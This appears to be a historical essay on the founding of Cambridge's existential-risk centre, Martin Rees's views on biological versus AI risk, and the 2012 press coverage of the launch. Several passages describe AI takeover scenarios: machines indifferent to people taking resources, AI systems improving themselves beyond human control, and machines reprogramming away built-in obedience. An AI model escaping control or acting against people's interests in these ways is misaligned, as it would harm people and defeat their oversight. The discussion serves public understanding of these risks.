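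So AI may have ranked below biotechnology mostly because Rees expected it to arrive later. But if researchers need decades to learn how to control such machines, they have to start decades before anyone builds one, so on Rees's own timetable 2012 was not too early. By November 2014 he was mentioning the two technologies together. *Catastrophic Risks* (Rees, 2014), the abstract of a lecture at Harvard, lists "(even more) biotech, advanced AI, geo-engineering" after nuclear technology as sources of danger. CSER's *Martin Rees comments in the New Statesman* has an extract from the published lecture in which he says he is straying far from his expertise and speaking as a "citizen scientist".

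By 2012 Rees was already known for offering bets on a biological catastrophe, and in 2017 the Harvard psychologist Steven Pinker accepted one for $400. According to Ridley, a science writer who is friendly with both men, Rees predicted that a single case of bioterror or bioerror would cause a million casualties within a six-month period starting no later than the end of 2020. Ostertag quotes the terms, which define a bioerror as something that has the same effect as a terror attack but happens inadvertently. Casualties should include people who need hospital treatment, so Rees could win without a million deaths.

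Covid-19 then caused far more than a million casualties, and the outcome of the bet depended on whether the virus had come from a laboratory accident. About 18 months into the pandemic, UnHerd reported that the bet had expired without being settled. Rees returned to it in the New Statesman in June 2021 in *Martin Rees and Steven Pinker* (Rees, 2021), which the magazine introduced by asking whether it was time to decide a winner. Ridley expected Rees to pay but thought this would be the wrong result.

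The bet is good evidence that Rees thought a biological disaster was both likely and near. It doesn't show how severe he thought the disaster would be, since a million casualties is a tiny fraction of humanity. Someone could have made the same bet and still believed, as Tallinn did, that AI was far more likely than a biological disaster to end the species.

### His view in 2025 and 2026

Rees has since become more explicit about AI, and mostly more sceptical of the danger that worries Tallinn. The podcast Keen On America interviewed him the day after it interviewed Geoffrey Hinton, an AI pioneer and 2024 Nobel laureate in physics who has warned that AI could cause human extinction. According to the host's summary, Rees was "very skeptical" of a takeover by AI. He was more afraid of engineered pathogens, and of a failure in the networks that run electricity and the internet, after which society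 might collapse within "two or three days".

On 4 June 2026 Rees said much the same in the House of Lords, during a short debate on whether the government should introduce a bill to regulate AI (Hansard, 2026). He said that experts such as Hinton spoke of human extinction and that this "may be an exaggeration" (Rees, 2026, *AI Regulation Bill*). He was less concerned about "science fiction scenarios of a takeover by superintelligence" than about the breakdown or sabotage of electricity grids, GPS and the internet, which could cause a collapse that spread around the world.

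Some of the other speakers were more alarmed than Rees. Lord Watson, a Labour peer, said that humans would lose control once AI systems could develop further AI systems by themselves. Lord Tarassenko told the House that Anthropic put the chance of such self-improvement by 2028 at more than 50 per cent. Rees did not explain why he thought Hinton exaggerated, but each speaker had only about two minutes.

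Rees returned to his old contrast between bombs and viruses. He said that international control of atomic energy works because building a bomb takes large, conspicuous facilities, whereas people who make viruses or commit cybercrime are hard to control. Rees did not say so, but by that test the most advanced AI is closer to the bomb, because companies train it in enormous data centres. Governments could therefore probably enforce the halt Tallinn wants more easily than they could supervise every biology laboratory.

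Two months later, in the Physics Today article *Multidisciplinary teams seek ways to mitigate existential threats*, Feder (2026) asked Rees what his worst nightmare was. Rees named an engineered pandemic or the breakdown of global networks. "A lone person in a lab can create a pathogen," he said, and he did not know how to remove that risk without intrusive surveillance. He also said that the potential impact of such threats was growing as AI and biotechnology advanced.

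Rees's ranking of these risks has therefore changed very little since 2012. Engineered disease is still at the top, now joined by the failure of networks, and an AI takeover remains lower down. The one piece of contrary evidence is a podcast summary on CSER's website, from 2024 or earlier, in which the interviewer says that Rees considers AI "among one of the foremost existential risks". The interviewer's wording would also fit what Rees says now if "AI" includes the help it can give to terrorists and the harm it can do to networks, as well as a machine that seizes control.

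It is harder to say whether Rees's ranking of the risks should have changed. In 2014 he placed the risk from AI later in the century, partly because computers were still poor at perceiving and acting in the physical world. They have since become much better at visual recognition. In 2015 he was thinking 10 to 20 years ahead, a period that began in 2025. If he ranked AI second because it was further off, he should have ranked it higher as it came closer, unless he has some other reason to doubt an AI takeover.

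Rees may not think a takeover would be the worst outcome. In August 2025 he gave an interview about what should come after humanity. According to the host's summary in The Trajectory's *If They're Conscious, We Should Step Aside*, he sees humans as a stepping stone between Darwinian life and minds that design their own successors, and he would regard the loss of that future as a greater tragedy than the loss of the species. He had already written about a post-human future in *How soon will robots take over the world?* (Rees, 2015). Hossenfelder raised a similar issue after Tallinn's talk in Copenhagen, when she asked why anyone should mind if a more intelligent species took over. Tallinn plainly does mind, while Rees's answer seems to depend on whether the machines would be conscious, which nobody yet knows how to establish.

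## How the press reported the launch

The University of Cambridge announced the centre on Sunday 25 November 2012. By the next day Google News listed 119 sources for the story, and many journalists had made it about killer robots. The university's announcement, which was mostly about machine intelligence, had given them some material for this. It mentioned that I. J. Good later advised Stanley Kubrick on *2001: A Space Odyssey*, in which a computer called HAL turns against its crew. The picture at the top was titled "Light cycles", the name of the racing machines in another science fiction film, *Tron*. Price also admitted that some of the ideas could seem like science fiction, but he thought it would be an extra danger if serious researchers avoided them for that reason.

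### From the announcement to the headlines

The Associated Press, an American news agency that supplies stories to newspapers around the world, published a report the same day. *Cambridge to study technology's risk to humans* (Hui, 2012) quotes Price at length, including remarks that are not in the announcement. Price told the agency that the danger would come from machines that bore people no malice but "whose interests don't include us", and that he wanted to move the subject into "the respectable scientific community". The report is sober in tone, with one mention of HAL and none of the Terminator.

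The coverage narrowed the centre's subject. In the announcement, Price had said that "our technologies" could "threaten our own existence". Hui applied that phrase to "super intelligent technology, including artificial intelligence". The next morning Legge (2012), in *Will machines kill mankind?*, a story for The Independent, applied it to super-intelligent technology alone. IT Pro later reported, in *Cambridge University boffins to combat rise of the machines*, that the centre would study how artificial intelligence could "threaten our own existence", and left out the other technologies. All three stories misspell Tallinn's first name as "Jann", so Legge and IT Pro probably worked from Hui's agency report.

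The BBC changed Price's remarks more. The Associated Press quoted him as saying that "dismissing the concerns is dangerous", because nobody knows how serious the risks are or how soon they might arrive. In BBC News' *Risk of robot uprising wiping out human race to be studied*, "the scientists" say it would be dangerous to dismiss concerns about a robot uprising. Price had not mentioned an uprising, and a machine that is indifferent to people has no reason to stage one. The BBC article included his line about machines that are not malicious further down, below a picture of the Terminator.

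The BBC listed biotechnology, artificial life, nanotechnology and climate change as the subjects the centre would study. The founders' list, which Complex's *New Cambridge Research Center Aims to Save Us From Robopocalypse* (2012) quotes from the centre's website, has the same items in the same order but begins with AI. The BBC left AI off its list even though its headline was about AI, perhaps because the reporter thought the rest of the story covered it.

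The Sun, a British tabloid, reported that Cambridge University was opening a centre for "Terminator studies". Fox News carried the story in the United States under the headline *'Terminator center' to open at Cambridge University*. It said the centre would investigate the "four greatest threats" to the human species: AI, climate change, nuclear war and rogue biotechnology. The founders' list does not rank the threats, and it includes nanotechnology but not nuclear war.

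The technology news site SiliconANGLE combined the two versions on 27 November. Its article *Center For Study Of Existential Risk To Assess "Terminator" Threat* (2012) called the BBC's four subjects the "four greatest threats". AI was not one of the four, even though the headline was about the "Terminator" threat. The site also put quotation marks around some of the BBC reporter's own words about robots becoming smarter than humans, which made them appear to be Price's.

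| Source | AI | Biotechnology | Nanotechnology | Climate change | Nuclear war |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Founders' list, as quoted by Complex | yes | yes | yes | yes | no |
| BBC News | no | yes | yes | yes | no |
| The Sun, as carried by Fox News | yes | yes | no | yes | yes |
| SiliconANGLE | no | yes | yes | yes | no |

Tallinn's remark in the taxi changed in a similar way. According to the announcement, he thought AI was more likely to kill him than cancer or heart disease only "in his pessimistic moments". The technology site The Register fairly reported that he "sometimes" felt this, but its headline dropped the qualifier and applied the claim to readers: "You're more likely to die from robots than cancer". The Escapist's *What Will Kill You First, Cancer or Robots?*, which cites The Register as its source, answered "Probably Robots". Price himself may have strengthened the remark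 a little, since his New York Times essay two months later described Tallinn as thinking the two chances were equal.

Some journalists also misjudged the founders. Complex reported that AGI was "of particular concern to the trio", which was true of Tallinn and Price, but Rees worried more about biological risks. The Canadian magazine Maclean's ran the headline *Three technophobes join forces to battle the rise of the machines*, although Tallinn had helped to build Skype.

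### Counting Terminators

The day after the announcement, betterthanwell posted links to 16 of the stories on LessWrong, and a reader called Manfred went through them. He found that eight had a picture from the Terminator films and 11 mentioned the Terminator in the text. Only New Scientist's story had neither a Terminator picture nor a reference in the text to HAL or to Arnold Schwarzenegger, the films' star.

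One reader made this count from stories that another reader had picked out, within two days of the launch, from a much larger number. Nobody seems to have checked it. The stories were not independent, since some of the journalists were copying from the same few reports. The count is also based on film references, which are a poor measure of accuracy. Hui's report fails Manfred's test because of one sentence about HAL, although it gives Price's argument correctly. New Scientist passed, even though its list of dangers began with robots escaping human control.

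The Terminator films do mislead people about the argument, however. The BBC explained that Skynet, the films' computer system, becomes self-aware and fights back against humans. Price's example of a furniture factory that takes over resources people need involves neither self-awareness nor hostility. A reader called betterthanwell wanted journalists at least to distinguish a humanoid killer robot, which he thought wholly implausible, from a computer system that launches nuclear weapons, which he found "not completely far-fetched". Another reader was more relaxed, and said his conversations about the subject usually started with the Terminator and moved on through drones and Skynet to general AI, with people stopping wherever they felt comfortable.

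The technology writer Wendy Grossman noticed the imbalance that same week. In net.wars' *Robot wars* (2012), she wrote that the founders had listed many threats but everyone was fixing on "KILLER ROBOTS". She had just taken part in a Voice of Russia radio discussion that did the same, although she considered synthetic biology "a much more immediately dangerous field". She attributed this to people's instinct to credit anything that moves by itself with intelligence, which makes a robot vacuum cleaner seem cleverer than a dishwasher. She did think killer machines were a real threat, but by that she meant autonomous weapons. Human Rights Watch had called for a ban on them the week before.

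### The publicity campaign and the Sunday Times

Ó hÉigeartaigh, then still at FHI, told LessWrong that the founders had run a "deliberate and well-orchestrated" campaign to make a "media splash" and that he believed the campaign was over. He was pleased with the result, because "even the term getting out there is a positive". Nothing he wrote suggests that the founders wanted the coverage to mention the Terminator. Years later, as the centre's executive director, he told Sergay, in the interviews published by Templeton World Charity Foundation, that a film always needs a protagonist and a good story, and that people who think too much about films may prepare for only a few of the ways things could go wrong.

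Ó hÉigeartaigh was less happy with an article by Bryan Appleyard in The Sunday Times, which he called "a bit unfortunate". The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), where Yudkowsky worked, complained about the article. According to MIRI's *Once again, a reporter thinks our positions are the opposite* (2012), Appleyard quoted Yudkowsky as saying "You would not kill a baby" and took him to mean that such a norm would be easy to program into a machine. Appleyard judged this simplistic, since SS officers had killed babies. MIRI replied that it had been arguing for a decade that programming moral norms directly would not work, because human values are more complicated than people realise. It told Appleyard this and, by its account, he denied making a mistake.

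MIRI disputed what Appleyard inferred from the quotation, but not the quotation itself. Its evidence is strong, since it could cite its own earlier publications for the opposite view. Appleyard may have honestly reported what he understood from a conversation, but he misdescribed the position of the man he was criticising.

Appleyard also said that the Cambridge group had "a much more sophisticated grasp of these issues". His example was Price's remark that human minds occupy a "tiny corner" of the space of possible minds. MIRI pointed out that Yudkowsky had made the same point, using much the same image, in a paper he wrote in 2005. Appleyard was therefore praising a Cambridge professor for an idea closely associated with Yudkowsky, whom he had just dismissed. The founders wanted the university's name to make people listen, and here it did, but at the expense of Yudkowsky, from whom Tallinn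 had learned much of the argument.

### Objections and replies

A few writers argued with the project instead of joking about it. In *Waiting for the end of the world*, a column for the New Statesman, Brooks (2012) thought the founders overestimated human importance, because natural catastrophes were much scarier. He expected a supervolcano to erupt within the next 100,000 years, which could darken the sky for years and starve billions of people. He also estimated that perhaps two asteroid impacts of global significance occur every million years.

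Those figures support the founders' case more than Brooks's. They work out at roughly one chance in 1,000 per century for the volcano and one in 5,000 for the asteroid. Rees told WNYC Studios that asteroid impacts were no more likely now than they had been for the Neanderthals, whereas the risks people create are new and growing. Price answered, in the essay excerpted in *Technology and existential risk* (2013), that natural risks were "arguably" minor beside technological ones. He had to qualify the claim because nobody has a comparable figure for the technological risks.

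Brooks also doubted that an engineered virus could cause extinction, since most of humanity had survived every pandemic so far. Past pandemics are weak evidence about a virus designed to kill. But the objection counts against Rees, who ranked biological threats first and later conceded that the disasters he described would not kill everyone.

Brooks complained that people had been trying to build self-aware machines for decades "without success", and that such machines might not want to destroy anyone. His first point is weaker now that AI systems help to develop their successors. Gwynne Dyer's newspaper column *Existential risks* was more careful in its doubts. Dyer accepted that computers would overtake the brain in processing power, but asked why this should make them self-aware, and why a self-aware machine should see humans as rivals. He found no useful evidence either way. Price's argument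 depends on neither assumption, since gorillas are dying out without being anyone's rivals. Dyer's last question, which is harder for both the founders' critics and their supporters, was whether anyone could build obedience so deeply into a machine that it could never reprogram itself. He thought this "a fairly tall order".

Brooks's last objection was that projects like this one concentrate on disasters that would mainly hit rich countries, such as a nuclear strike on a capital city or a power failure. He said rising seas threaten poorer places with "total wipeout", and suggested a Tuvalu Project for Existential Risk, whose members might welcome a small nuclear war among the major powers. Climate change was on the founders' list from the start, and a disaster that killed everyone would also kill people in Tuvalu. But the complaint fits Rees's favourite examples, failing power grids and empty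 supermarkets, fairly well.

Anders Sandberg, a researcher at FHI, tried to explain why people laughed. His post *Terminator studies and the silliness heuristic*, on the Oxford blog Practical Ethics, described a habit of dismissing claims because they look silly, without checking whether they are true. An idea can look silly because it offends common sense, has no practical use, is believed by low-status people, or is politically unacceptable. It can also look silly by association, so when an editor puts a red-eyed robot beside a story about AI risk, readers take the risk no more seriously than the robot.

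Sandberg thought the press made this worse. In his view, staid old Cambridge studying wild threats is a good story, so journalists report it. They illustrate it with familiar images, then copy one another, adding a little distortion each time. Other people, including other journalists, form their impressions from these reports, and the process repeats. SiliconANGLE's list of threats is a small example of this copying.

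Sandberg accepted that some strange ideas don't deserve research. Few people would pay for a study of the danger from summoning demons, while most would pay astronomers to settle a disagreement about whether a large asteroid was going to hit the Earth. He thought AI was more like the asteroid because experts disagreed about it, and he argued that people can reduce future risks of their own making far more easily than existing risks. Practical Ethics readers who thought AI was more like the demons would want a stronger case, particularly as Sandberg also doubted how much the experts knew. But his argument supports only an investigation, which is all the founders had asked for.

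His advice on publicity fit poorly with what the founders had just done. Researchers could choose a title so dull that no journalist would misrepresent it, he wrote, but then nobody would fund them. He thought it best to build slowly from one sensible claim to the next, which might take a lifetime and "cannot be done in a sound-bite". The founders had no staff and little money, so they could not wait that long.

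Bostrom had already made a more practical case for the project. He told io9 that it would increase the world's effort on existential risk by perhaps a fifth. He probably said this before the November coverage and so was not answering the critics. He believed such an increase would make the centre one of the most worthwhile projects in the world, and he hoped other universities would copy it. He was not neutral, since he advised the centre and ran a similar institute. His figure measures effort, not how much safer anyone would be, and it implies that all the work on the problem worldwide in 2012 equalled that of about five centres of the size the founders hoped for.

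### Rees on the coverage

Rees was good-humoured about the press's use of film robots. Brooke Gladstone began her radio interview with him by playing a clip from *The Terminator*, and told listeners he was not related to its hero, Kyle Reese. Rees told her that pictures of film robots had given the launch "all the ingredients of a good story". He said he had been "amazed at the generally positive response" and hoped the centre would "exert a bit of propaganda" so that people took the threats more seriously.

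When Gladstone admitted that a disaster's likelihood has little to do with how much coverage it gets, Rees agreed and said this was a reason to have academics decide which risks deserved attention. According to the WNYC Studios transcript, he thought the "most journalistically appealing risks" might be the least probable, and he wanted the academics to draw attention to risks that people still refused to think about.
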